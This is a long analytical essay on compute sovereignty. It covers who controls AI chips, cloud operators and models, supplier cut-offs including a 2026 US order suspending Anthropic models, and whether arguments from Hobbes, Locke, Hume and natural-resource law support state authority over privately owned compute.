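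TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* calls compute almost a textbook case of both effects. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, because they need this for billing. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators with a warrant demand data that an American company holds in any country. The November 2026 chip rule also requires suppliers to find out who an operator's customers are.

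### Three levels of compute sovereignty

In *人工智能计算主权*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They argue that which level matters most depends on what a government wants. A government worried about a cut undersea cable needs data centres at home, while one worried about sanctions needs to consider which country's companies own them.

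The method comes from an earlier census by the same three researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They listed the 187 cloud regions that six American and Chinese companies offered in October 2023, checked which Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each, and interviewed ten specialists. Seventeen countries and territories, which they call the "Compute North", offered the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, both suited to training. Thirteen more, the "Compute South", had only the older V100, which is too slow for training large models but adequate for running many of them. The rest of the world, the "Compute Desert", had no AI chips in these companies' clouds.

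Cloud companies put their most powerful clusters near the first large developers, in the United States, partly because a developer loses little by sending a training run to another continent. They spread the chips for inference more evenly, partly because a voice assistant feels slow when it answers from another continent.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a country in the Compute North could demand an audit before anyone trains a model on its territory, while one in the Compute South could at least decide which models run there. The power over training seems weak when a regulator acts alone, since a developer that dislikes one country's audit can train in another.

 

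These categories can mislead. Taiwan falls in the Compute South despite its chip factories. The census covers only commercial clouds, so Finland falls in the Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a public supercomputer with 11,912 graphics chips.

ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries are sovereign under the later study's strictest test of location and operation, which requires domestic companies to run the data centres on a country's own soil. The European countries no longer qualify if the chips must also be domestic.

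### What stops when a supplier refuses

A hypothetical state owns a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia chips. An American cloud company operates it, and the state's ministries use it mainly to run a closed American model. The times below are rough estimates based on how such systems work.

| Who refuses | What stops | How soon | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Every service that uses the model | Hours | An open-weight model on the same chips, in days or weeks |
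| Cloud operator | Possibly everything in the building | The same day, if it has remote control | Another operator or the state's own engineers, in weeks or months |
| Chip supplier | Nothing at first, then repairs and expansion | Months to years | Another country's chips, if they are good enough and available |

Running a closed model in its own building gives a state little protection against losing access, because the operator controls the copy and the developer can ask the operator to withdraw access. The state's engineers could load an open-weight model within days, but it would be perhaps three to eight months behind the frontier, and they would have to test every service again.

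The operator could do more immediate damage by refusing service, because its software checks who may log in, assigns work to chips and manages storage. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* recommends that customers control their own encryption keys, which keeps outsiders from reading the data but doesn't keep the servers running. The state owns the building and could take it over, but it would need engineers who could rebuild the system without the operator's software.

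An operator may also refuse service without a government order. In 2025 Microsoft "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in *The Guardian*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers.

If Nvidia refused, the 10,000 installed chips would keep working. Nvidia has no proven means of switching them off remotely, and Ansari rates enforcement built into chips among the least mature forms of compute governance. He cites an estimate that metering on the chip itself would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to become widespread. The damage would come from standing still. Suppose the data centre starts with 1% of the world's compute, 5% of its chips fail each year, and the world's stock keeps tripling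 each year. After two years its share is

1% × 0.95² / 3² = 0.1%

If a state lost access to its AI model, a spare model would help within days, but the state could not quickly replace its chip supplier. If its model, chip and cloud suppliers are all American, the US government could also order all three to refuse service at the same time. A ministry that couldn't log in to its servers would then be unable to use even an open-weight model hosted on them.

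### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States has cut off foreign users of an AI model once. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that three days later the company received an export control directive to suspend access by any foreign national. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees.

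After a US order limited foreign access to its top-tier AI models, Anthropic disabled them for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. That same night, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the models for "all users in all regions" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). Even customers using the models through a data centre in their own country would have lost access.

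Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. Anthropic says much weaker models could find the same flaws, though it had an interest in showing this. After Anthropic added a new safeguard, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. General access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The ministry in the earlier example could have switched to another Anthropic model on the evening of the order, because the order named only two models. Without a substitute, it would have lost $38 million over the 19 days.

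Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the case the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The case supports the table's estimate of hours, but it is weaker evidence that Washington would use a cut-off to extract concessions, since the government seems to have asked nothing of other countries.

The order also harmed the United States. American customers lost access to the models, and the National Security Agency reportedly did too, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*. Greenberg Traurig advises developers' business customers to consider verifying nationality. If developers learn to do this themselves, a later order could exclude only foreigners. Such an order would harm Americans much less, so the United States could threaten it more easily.

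In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* cites an Associated Press report that he lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president denied that the company had stopped services to the court. Another Microsoft executive told the British Parliament that the ICC had decided to turn off the account, but Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company later asked to change that evidence. The case is a reasonable warning about sanctions, but it doesn't establish that Microsoft cut off Khan or the court.

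### Capacity delivered in Europe, India and the Gulf

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, according to GZERO Media. But a project can be little more than an announcement. All countries other than the United States, China and India, including all of Europe, Japan and the Gulf, together have only about 16% of the world's delivered compute, according to the customs-based figures.

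Europe's public machines are real but small. LUMI's chips come from the American company AMD and run at about 383 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, compared with the H100's 989 trillion. LUMI therefore has

11,912 × 383 / 989 = 4,600

JUPITER, a German supercomputer that opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's speed. JUPITER and the LUMI supercomputer together have less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI was using in December 2025. In 2024 Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought LUMI might become a serious alternative to the commercial clouds for AI development, but frontier developers now use far more compute than it has.

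These machines add independent decision-makers, since public bodies own them and decide who uses them, but they don't add an independent chip supplier. The EU's 2026 technology-sovereignty package aims to add one as well, by supporting European chips, models and cloud services. GZERO Media cites an estimate that sovereignty in cloud and AI alone could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years. The package is still a plan and doesn't yet specify how many chips will run.

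One dispute over the package was about which companies should count as European. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reports that before the Commission unveiled the package, the heads of 25 European cloud companies asked for rules on ownership and "effective control", modelled on those of the European Defence Fund. Such rules would make it harder for a foreign government to order an operator to cut off service. They would also help the companies that proposed them, and might leave buyers with less compute to choose from, since European companies run very few of the AI hubs in the census.

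India's government instead pays part of the price when researchers and start-ups rent chips from private companies, most of them Indian. By late 2025 it had arranged access to about 38,000 chips. Customs records now show India with 1.6% of the world's AI computing capacity. If it already had that share of the 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, its total was about 320,000, and the public programme covered at most an eighth of it. The scheme makes India more independent by supporting several domestic operators, but nearly all of them depend on American chips.

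The Gulf states started with very few AI chips. In the October 2023 census, the three cloud regions in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the two in Qatar had none of the AI chips counted, and Saudi Arabia had one region with V100s. The largest Gulf project announced since is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate with Nvidia chips. Its partners planned one gigawatt of capacity, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI used for OpenAI, 200 megawatts would power about 180,000 H100-equivalents, far more than Europe's two supercomputers have. But Stargate UAE would mostly be a new site for existing American suppliers. The UAE would gain legal authority over the building and a share in its success, but OpenAI would still decide what its models do.

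Some suppliers market their AI products as a way for countries to gain sovereignty. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls this "sovereignty as a service", with Nvidia supplying the hardware for national "AI factories" and cloud companies offering versions of their services under more local control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell. These products can give a country more control over its data and how it uses a model, but the study concludes that buyers will "remain structurally dependent" on the sellers, as quoted by CIO Dive.

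### Macron's proposal to pool compute

In September 2026 French president Emmanuel Macron invited countries such as India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment as a "third way" between the United States and China, but the invitation itself added no computing capacity.

A pool could be useful without matching the frontier. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a limited amount of shared compute could make dependence "reversible", because members would have something to fall back on if a supplier refused to serve them. If 16 chips can handle 200 tasks at once, as assumed earlier, a machine with JUPITER's 24,000 chips could handle 300,000 with an open-weight model. A machine that size would be far too small to train a frontier model, but it might keep hospitals and tax offices working through a cut-off, provided that the members had tested the open-weight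 model beforehand and agreed whose work came first.

When countries pool their compute, the pool's rules determine whether it adds an independent decision-maker. If a joint body can assign chips in any member's territory, a country that loses its operator can move its work to another member's machines. If each government can withdraw its own chips in a crisis, members have only each other's promises, which they are most likely to break when everyone is short of compute. Members would also need different operators, since five sites run by Microsoft could all stop on the same day.

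A pool could also bargain with chip suppliers. In Hirschman's terms, a supplier has more to lose by cutting off a large group of buyers than by cutting off one small country. Sovereign AI projects account for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales, enough to matter to the company if many of those buyers acted together. But Nvidia can sell to others while chips are scarce, and the US government can forbid sales that Nvidia wants to make.

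## Do arguments for sovereign authority over scarce resources apply to compute?

Governments claimed authority over land, grain and minerals long before they licensed the sale of chips. Several of the reasons philosophers gave for this authority start from scarcity. If there isn't enough of something for everyone, people will fight over it unless someone settles who gets it. Compute is scarce too, but unlike an oil field, a chip can be shipped anywhere and goes out of date within a few years, and factories can produce more.

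An argument for one kind of government authority over compute may not support another. A right to regulate lets a government set general rules, such as a duty to report large training runs. A right to command lets it order a particular owner to stop a run or give a hospital priority. Only a right to own would let it keep the chips, sell them and collect the income.

### Hobbes on property and the common power

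Thomas Hobbes gave the sovereign the most. In *Of the Nutrition and Procreation of a Commonwealth*, chapter 24 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues roughly as follows:

1. Where there is no common power, everything belongs to whoever can take it and keep it by force.
2. Secure property therefore exists only where laws settle who owns what.
3. Only the sovereign makes laws.
4. The sovereign therefore distributes property, and a subject's title excludes other subjects but not the sovereign.

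Hobbes's argument still applies even though people manufacture chips, because he counts labour as a commodity like any other. He also mentions states with barely enough land to live on that grew powerful by trading and by selling goods made from imported materials. Singapore and Taiwan roughly fit that description. The first three steps of his argument also hold up fairly well for compute. Amazon's ownership of the chips in Indiana is useful only because courts enforce its contracts and police keep intruders out.

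The last step of the argument is weak, because property can depend on law without the lawmaker being free to take it. Marriage also depends on law, yet few people conclude that a government may decide who marries whom. Hobbes would reply that subjects have authorised whatever the sovereign does. He accepts that a sovereign who distributes land against the common peace and security commits a breach of trust, but he doesn't allow subjects even to accuse the sovereign of injustice. Subjects would give up more by accepting this for compute than for land, because a ruler who took all the chips might use them to replace some of the people who could refuse his orders.

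In practice, a sovereign has less control over compute than over land. Landowners can't move their fields abroad, but a company that fears seizure can build its next data centre in another country, so a government with unlimited legal rights over compute may end up with few chips to distribute.

Hobbes himself thought it futile for a state to own a fixed portion of land to pay for government, because its expenses depend on events and on its neighbours' appetites, and because a careless ruler can sell the land or give it away. This objection applies more strongly to a national reserve of chips, because land lasts, while a reserve that nobody adds to soon becomes a tiny share of the world's compute. A government that followed Hobbes would tax and regulate data centres and buy compute when it needed some.

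Hobbes's argument about foreign trade applies best to compute. He writes that merchants must not decide for themselves what to sell abroad, because some would "furnish the enemy with means to hurt the commonwealth" for gain. This is close to the modern reason for export controls, and the argument would hold even if chips were plentiful.

### Locke on consent and labour

John Locke held that owners do have rights against their rulers. In chapter 11 of *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argues that people set up governments to protect their property, and that a government able to take it at will would leave them with none. A government may therefore regulate property but not take it without the owner's consent, by which Locke means the consent of the majority or its elected representatives. Someone who voted against a tax still owes it. In a democracy, this brings Locke closer to Hobbes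 than he first appears. On this view, a legislature could tax data centres heavily, but a president could not do so alone.

Locke also explains how a power of command can be nearly absolute without including ownership. A general can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon and can hang him for refusing, but he can't take a penny of the soldier's money, because taking it doesn't serve the purpose for which he has his power. By the same reasoning, a legislature might let officials order a cloud company to run vaccine research ahead of advertising during an epidemic, without giving them any claim to the chips or the company's fees.

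Locke writes that a person is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. Concentrated AI labour makes the one commander more worrying, since he would no longer need the 100,000 to obey him. But Locke assumes that each separate man can do only a little harm. If each had an AI system that could help him make a deadly pathogen, it might be safer to live under the one commander.

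In chapter 5, Locke explains the origin of property, starting from the premise that God gave the world to mankind in common. In his view, someone who gathers acorns or ploughs a field mixes his labour with it and so makes it his own, at least "where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". He adds that labour creates most of the value of useful things, nine-tenths by a modest estimate and often ninety-nine hundredths.

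Compute fits this better than farmland does. Take a data centre whose chips draw 100 megawatts. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the ratio in the earlier example of a 20,000-chip cluster, it runs 80,000 H100s. If each costs $30,000 and lasts four years, the chips cost $600 million a year. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs

100 × 8,760 × $50 = $43.8 million

a year, or about 7% of the two together. Even that 7% pays largely for power stations and the people who run them, so nature's share is smaller still. The prices are assumptions, and higher electricity prices would raise the figure, but it would remain very different from oil, which was in the ground before anyone arrived.

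If labour creates a property right in chips, that right belongs first to the companies that make them. Locke treats the turf his servant cuts as his own, so a chip made by TSMC's paid staff would belong to TSMC until TSMC sold it. A hyperscaler would then own the chip by buying it. This argument gives no share to the country that hosts the data centre or to the country where the chip's designer has its headquarters.

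Locke's condition that people leave "enough, and as good" for others is a weak objection to a company that buys most of a year's chips, because it limits what people take from nature and chips are manufactured. The supply of chips also grows, while the supply of land does not. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so an owner who held all of it at the start of the year and then stopped buying would have held only about a third at the end. To keep a dominant share, an owner has to keep buying or stop others from buying, and that is much easier for someone who controls a chokepoint such as EUV machines or advanced packaging. Locke's condition applies more strongly to the gallium, water and land at the start of the supply chain.

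Locke also says that nobody may take more than they can use before it spoils. Compute spoils faster than fruit, because an hour of chip time is lost as soon as it goes unused. But Locke lets people trade their surplus, such as by exchanging plums that would rot for nuts that keep. A cloud company that rents out its spare chips does much the same. Locke's limit would therefore allow owning a great many chips, but not leaving them idle to deny them to a competitor. Nor would it allow a government to stockpile chips and leave them unused.

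### Hume on plenty and famine

Hume argues in *Of Justice*, section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that the rules of property depend on their usefulness to society. If nature supplied everything without effort, nobody would bother to call anything "mine". In a starving city under siege, the rules would lapse because obeying them would no longer keep people alive. Property is useful in the ordinary condition between these extremes, where there is too little for everyone to take what they want but work can produce more.

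Compute is in that middle condition, since users compete for chips but factories can make more. Hume's account therefore favours ordinary property rules for chips. He thinks people should keep what they produce or improve so that they go on producing, and this reason is particularly strong for chips because they constantly need replacing.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and would bring in $12 billion. If the company expects a 20% chance that the government will seize it without payment before it earns anything, its expected return in billions is

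0.8 × 12 = 9.6

and it won't build. If it expects the government to repay the cost, the return is

0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6

and it will. A government that seizes an oil field still has the oil, even if it frightens away investors. One that seizes a data centre has chips that will soon be out of date, and it may have discouraged the people who would have supplied the next ones.

Hume allows the public to open granaries without the owners' consent, even in emergencies less desperate than a siege. Compute has no obvious equivalent today, because losing access to a chatbot doesn't threaten anyone's life. But when drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, payments and food deliveries stopped, and a country whose hospitals relied on AI could face a real emergency if it lost most of its chips. Just as a famine may justify taking grain without justifying taking the farm, the granary argument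 would then justify commanding enough capacity to keep the hospitals working until the emergency ended, but not keeping the data centre.

Whether a shortage justifies government allocation also depends on its cause. Bad weather can cause a famine, but compute is scarce partly because so few factories can make the best chips and partly because of law. Chinese companies would have more of Nvidia's best chips if the United States allowed the sales. A government that created a shortage and then cited it as the reason to allocate what was left would be arguing in a circle. It may have another good reason for the restriction, but then that reason, rather than the shortage, would have to justify the allocation.

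Scarce resources do not always need a sovereign to manage them. Garrido-Merchán recounts the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had managed for centuries under rules they made themselves. Ostrom was replying to the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that herders who shared an open pasture would ruin it, since each would gain from adding animals while all shared the damage. Many readers of Hardin concluded that shared resources need either private owners or a government to police them. Hardin's problem hardly arises for chips, because the owner of a data centre can easily keep others out. Public supercomputers could still adopt Ostrom's approach by letting the researchers who use them help write the rules for sharing time.

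Hume also warns against trying to make everyone's property equal. Differences in skill and effort would soon upset the balance, and restoring it would take a "most rigorous inquisition" whose authority would turn into tyranny. A law that gave every company the same amount of compute would have this problem, since inspectors would have to watch every data centre and constantly move chips around. A cap on the largest owner's share would need far less supervision. Hume adds that perfect equality would weaken the magistrates by making everyone's power nearly equal. If compute were divided equally, nobody, including the government, would have enough to restrain anyone else.

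### Danger as a reason for authority

Hume holds that the safety of the people is the supreme law. Societies established private property for the public's benefit, so they may set it aside for the same reason in extraordinary cases. This argument supports sovereign authority over compute better than the argument from scarcity does.

A government can forbid a training run that would probably produce a tool for making pathogens without showing that chips are natural resources or in short supply. A city can likewise forbid a landlord to store explosives in a block of flats, regardless of who made them or how many are for sale. As factories make more chips, there is less need to ration them, but the case for regulating such uses gets stronger because more people can afford enough chips to do something dangerous.

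Arguments from danger, however, support a narrower kind of authority. Fear of pathogens doesn't justify taking chips used to choose advertisements, or the income from those chips. Controlling chips also does little to prevent dangers that require few of them, such as a network attack that costs $46 to attempt.

One reasonable objection is that some things are too dangerous to be privately owned under any rules. Governments don't license private nuclear weapons, and an AI system might one day be as dangerous. If so, the danger would justify public ownership of that system, but not of chips in general. Several governments make a similar distinction with nuclear technology, keeping weapons for themselves while licensing private companies to run power stations.

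It also matters who decides what is dangerous. A ruler who could declare any use of compute a threat would have all the power Hobbes wanted to give him. Locke requires governments to rule by published, standing laws and authorised judges, not by sudden decrees. For compute, this would mean announcing in advance which training runs need approval and letting a developer appeal to a court. If the danger came from the government's own chips, for instance because it used them to read every citizen's messages, Hume's principle would be a reason to limit the government.

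### Permanent sovereignty over natural resources

By the middle of the twentieth century, foreign companies controlled oil and minerals in many poor countries, some of them newly independent. The UN General Assembly's *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962), better known as Resolution 1803, declared that "peoples and nations" have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and must use it for national development and their people's well-being. It passed by 87 votes to two, with twelve abstentions, according to the UN's history of the resolution, *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*.

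Under the resolution, a state may set the conditions on which foreign investors develop its resources. It may nationalise their property for reasons of public utility, security or the national interest, but it must pay the owner "appropriate compensation" under its own rules and international law. It must also keep in good faith the investment agreements it has freely made.

The resolution's reasoning doesn't apply to chips, because they are not natural wealth. An oil state supplies the oil itself, whereas a state that hosts a data centre supplies land, water and usually electricity. Its sovereignty over these lets it set terms for the investor, but it doesn't make imported Nvidia servers part of the nation's heritage.

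The compensation clause makes sense for manufactured goods, because someone has paid for them, but the short life of chips makes it harder to apply. The General Assembly expected an owner who disputes the amount to go through the national courts first, with arbitration if both sides agree. Suppose chips cost $1 billion and lose their value evenly over four years, and a government seizes them after one year, when they are worth $750 million. If the case takes three years, they will be worth nothing by the end, so returning them would not compensate the owner. The owner would need payment based on their value on the day of the seizure, plus interest. The resolution also leaves open whether "appropriate" compensation includes the profit the owner would have made from renting out the chips, which could be more than the chips were worth.

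In *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, the philosopher Leif Wenar (2008) argues that a country's natural resources belong to its people, so a ruler who sells them without the people's assent is selling stolen goods. He finds this principle in national constitutions and in the two main human rights covenants, whose shared first article lets all peoples dispose freely of their natural wealth. By his count, 151 of the 192 UN members had ratified at least one of the covenants. His clearest case is Equatorial Guinea, where President Obiang sold two-thirds of the oil to American companies while three-quarters of the population were malnourished.

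Wenar imagines Cuba secretly draining American oil through a pipe under the Gulf of Mexico. Americans would be furious, he says, because the oil is theirs. By contrast, a Brazilian company that rents Nvidia chips in Virginia pays the cloud company to use chips the cloud company bought, and takes nothing from the American people.

Wenar's argument does apply when a ruler turns natural resources into compute. A dictator could burn his country's gas to power a data centre and sell the computing abroad. On Wenar's reasoning, he would need the people's assent to use the gas this way, just as he would to export it. But if the costs were like those in the 100-megawatt example, the gas would account for no more than about 7% of what the foreign customer paid for.

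Some critics deny that a people can own resources at all. Crooked Timber's *Leif Wenar and the resource curse* (2008) asks why ownership by a people should be more persuasive than ownership by individuals, or by all humanity with local users paying a tax. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015) asks why gold that a woman finds in her own backyard should belong to the nation and not to her. With chips, it is even harder to say which people would be the owner, because making one Nvidia server takes Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and American designs.

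Wenar's distinction between a people and its rulers is still useful without his premise about ownership. The US government didn't own the H20 chips when it got Nvidia to agree to share revenue from their sale to China. It could ask for the money only because it could refuse an export licence. It holds that power on the public's behalf, so it is fair to ask whether the public's representatives had agreed to let it use the power to raise money.

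### The Texas grid

Chips need inputs, such as electricity, that are scarce in particular places, and governments already control who gets them. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) states that ERCOT and the state's utility regulator had to finish the audit before any project could proceed, and would refuse to connect any that failed to comply.

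Companies had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts of demand to the Texas grid, more than five times its record, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) puts the data centres' share at about 90%, or about 427 gigawatts. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that would run about 340 million H100s, seventeen times all the AI compute delivered worldwide by the end of 2025. Companies will not build all of this in Texas, so many of the requests must be speculative, and the regulators had a good reason to find out which were serious.

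Scarcity is a much better argument for sovereign authority over grid capacity than over chips. Locke notes that in a country like England, where the law keeps some land in common, nobody may enclose part of it without the consent of the other commoners, because what remained would not be as good for them. Everyone connected to the Texas grid shares its capacity in a similar way, although the grid isn't legally a commons, since private companies own many of the lines. If a new data centre overloads the grid, other people lose power, and new power stations and lines take years to build.

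Texas can regulate who connects to the grid and command large users to draw less power in an emergency. Senate Bill 6, a June 2025 law, covers both by imposing disclosure and curtailment duties on users of 75 megawatts or more (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Seventy-five megawatts can power about 60,000 H100s, not counting cooling, so the law reaches many of the clusters that matter most for AI. It does not give Texas ownership of the chips or any say over what they compute.

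Locke would probably have preferred Senate Bill 6 to the governor's pause. An elected legislature passed the bill, and it applies to every user above a published size. The governor's directive stopped the whole queue at once, and ERCOT suspended notices that it had promised developers for 7 August, so even a company that had met every published requirement had to wait. In the governor's favour, he acted through public bodies that already had legal duties to keep the grid reliable, and a blackout would have been worse than a delay.

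Seyfarth Shaw's *Texas Pauses Pending Data Center Grid Interconnections for Project-by-Project Audit* (2026) lists water use, public incentives, community effects and ownership as subjects of the audit besides electricity. Officials have sensible reasons to ask who owns a huge new user of power, but they could also use the answer to delay a company they disliked. Mobility gives the company some protection, because it can build in another state or perhaps generate its own power, but that protection is much weaker once it has put up the building.

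### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

If a Singaporean company rents 1,000 American-designed H100 chips in its Malaysian data centre to a Chinese developer, four governments have some claim to authority over those chips.

| State | Its connection | Argument that fits best | What the argument supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Land, power, water and courts | Hobbes on property and law; permanent sovereignty over the inputs | Regulating the site; commanding it in an emergency |
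| Singapore | The owner is its company | Hobbes on subjects' foreign trade | Regulating the owner |
| United States | Its companies designed and sold the chips | Hobbes on foreign trade; danger | Refusing sales or attaching conditions |
| China | The tenant is its company | Hobbes on subjects' foreign trade | Regulating the tenant |

None of the four gets ownership from these arguments. The Singaporean company bought the chips, and both Locke and Hume would protect its title. Malaysia might nationalise the data centre for a public purpose, but it would have to pay compensation, and it would be breaking a promise if it had assured the investor that it would not nationalise.

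Malaysia has the broadest claim to regulate because the owner chose to build there and relies on Malaysian courts to enforce the lease and Malaysian police to protect the building. The disclosure rule that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November fits this claim well. China can forbid its developer to do certain work in Malaysia, but the developer only rents the chips, so China's authority over the developer does not extend to the owner.

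The American claim is the hardest to classify. A thousand H100s exceed the limit in the November 2026 rule, so the United States requires a licence for the rental. The chips' American design doesn't give the United States a property right in them, because Nvidia sold them. Hobbes supports its power to restrict what Nvidia sells abroad, but not a power over the Singaporean owner, who is not an American subject. If the owner accepted conditions when it bought the chips, it made a promise, and Hume thinks people should keep promises because trade depends on them. If it bought the chips before anyone mentioned such conditions, the United States has to base its claim on danger.

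The strength of the argument from danger depends on what the Chinese developer is doing. A model that reads X-rays threatens nobody. One that guides missiles may threaten the United States without threatening Malaysia, while one that helps people make pathogens threatens all four countries. The United States limits the number of chips, mostly regardless of their use, because a supplier can't know in advance what a tenant will train. That precaution is defensible, but it is a weaker reason to overrule a foreign owner than evidence of a dangerous project.

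If the United States told the owner to end the lease and Malaysia told the owner to honour it, no court would have clear authority over both governments. Hobbes would expect each to use whatever force it had. Malaysia could send police to the building, and the United States could withhold the owner's next chips. Locke describes a more peaceful practice, in which states agree on what belongs to each and give up claims to the rest. That favours Malaysia, because the building is on its territory. The two governments could also agree in advance which tenants and uses to allow.

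The four countries would agree more easily about danger than about scarcity. Two countries can't both use the same hour of a chip's time, but all four could ban work on pathogens, and each could enforce the ban on the company it controls. They would probably not agree about the missile model, and Malaysia would have to decide whether to offend China or the United States.

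## What governments can command when compute is privately owned

Malaysia could send police into the data centre used by the Chinese tenant, a power the Singaporean owner does not have. Some writers nevertheless think the largest technology companies have become rulers of a kind. In "The Technopolar Moment" (2021), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that a few of them rival states in influence and hold a form of sovereignty over "digital space", where they make and enforce the rules. One of his examples was from January 2021, when Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts after a mob attacked the US Capitol, without an order from any court or legislature.

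### Starlink in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept much of the Ukrainian army and government online. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so that its naval drones could attack the Russian fleet, but Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused. The case strongly supports Bremmer's thesis, because one businessman decided where a country's military could use its weapons.

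But Musk could make this decision only because the US government hadn't made it for him. He later said he would have switched on the coverage if the president had ordered it, and he would have had good reason to comply, since SpaceX needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave American officials a say in the terms.

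Companies have no police, courts or power to tax, so even Amazon relies on the state to enforce its contracts. Governments can treat companies harshly. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

Bremmer is right that companies have power over matters governments haven't settled, including much about AI, but that power is narrower than sovereignty. How long they keep it depends on what governments may lawfully order. The five leading developers are all American, so American law matters most.

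### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to fill a national defence order before its other orders. Suppose the Pentagon orders 90 days' use of 100,000 H100s from a cloud company whose data centres are full. The company has to move other customers aside, and the Act protects it if they sue for breach of contract. Wilful refusal is a crime. The Pentagon still has to pay, and at an assumed $2 per chip-hour the bill is

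100,000 × 24 × 90 × $2 = $432 million

The company keeps its chips and can rent them to its old customers when the 90 days are over.

Under the Defense Production Act, a priority order requires a supplier to serve the government first, but it is unclear whether it lets officials redesign the product. The Commerce Department's rules allow a supplier to reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without its safety training is a different product, and that a ban on mass surveillance is one of its usual terms. No court has ruled on either argument. The Act also lets the president control how chips are distributed among civilians, but only after finding that they are scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian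 market.

The Act defines "national defense" broadly enough to cover some civilian emergencies. The first Trump administration used the Act to get General Motors to make ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Biden administration based its 2023 reporting rule for large AI models on it. In October 2026, Trump used the Act's section on financial support to expand oil production and refining (Akin, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act*, 2026). Grabow calls the law a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" in *The Defense Production Act* (2026).

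The Act can also help competitors cooperate. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump used it in 2026 to let munitions companies and the government make "voluntary agreements" about production. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. This might help AI developers who wanted to coordinate a slowdown, though government officials would have to approve and supervise their agreement.

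Congress has to keep renewing most of the Act. The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 3 September 2026 extended expiring "defense production" authorities, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. That law funds the government until 11 December, and the extension probably ends then too. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would need to pass at least another temporary extension for the various authorities expiring then. If the Act's temporary parts lapsed, the president would lose the power to issue priority orders but could still arrange voluntary agreements, because Congress made that section permanent.

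A priority order checks private power, because a cloud company can't serve a higher-paying advertiser before the army. But it also gives the compute to the executive branch, the part of government that most needs constitutional limits.

### Seizure after *Youngstown*

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do so. Neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered authorising such seizures in 1947 and decided against it.

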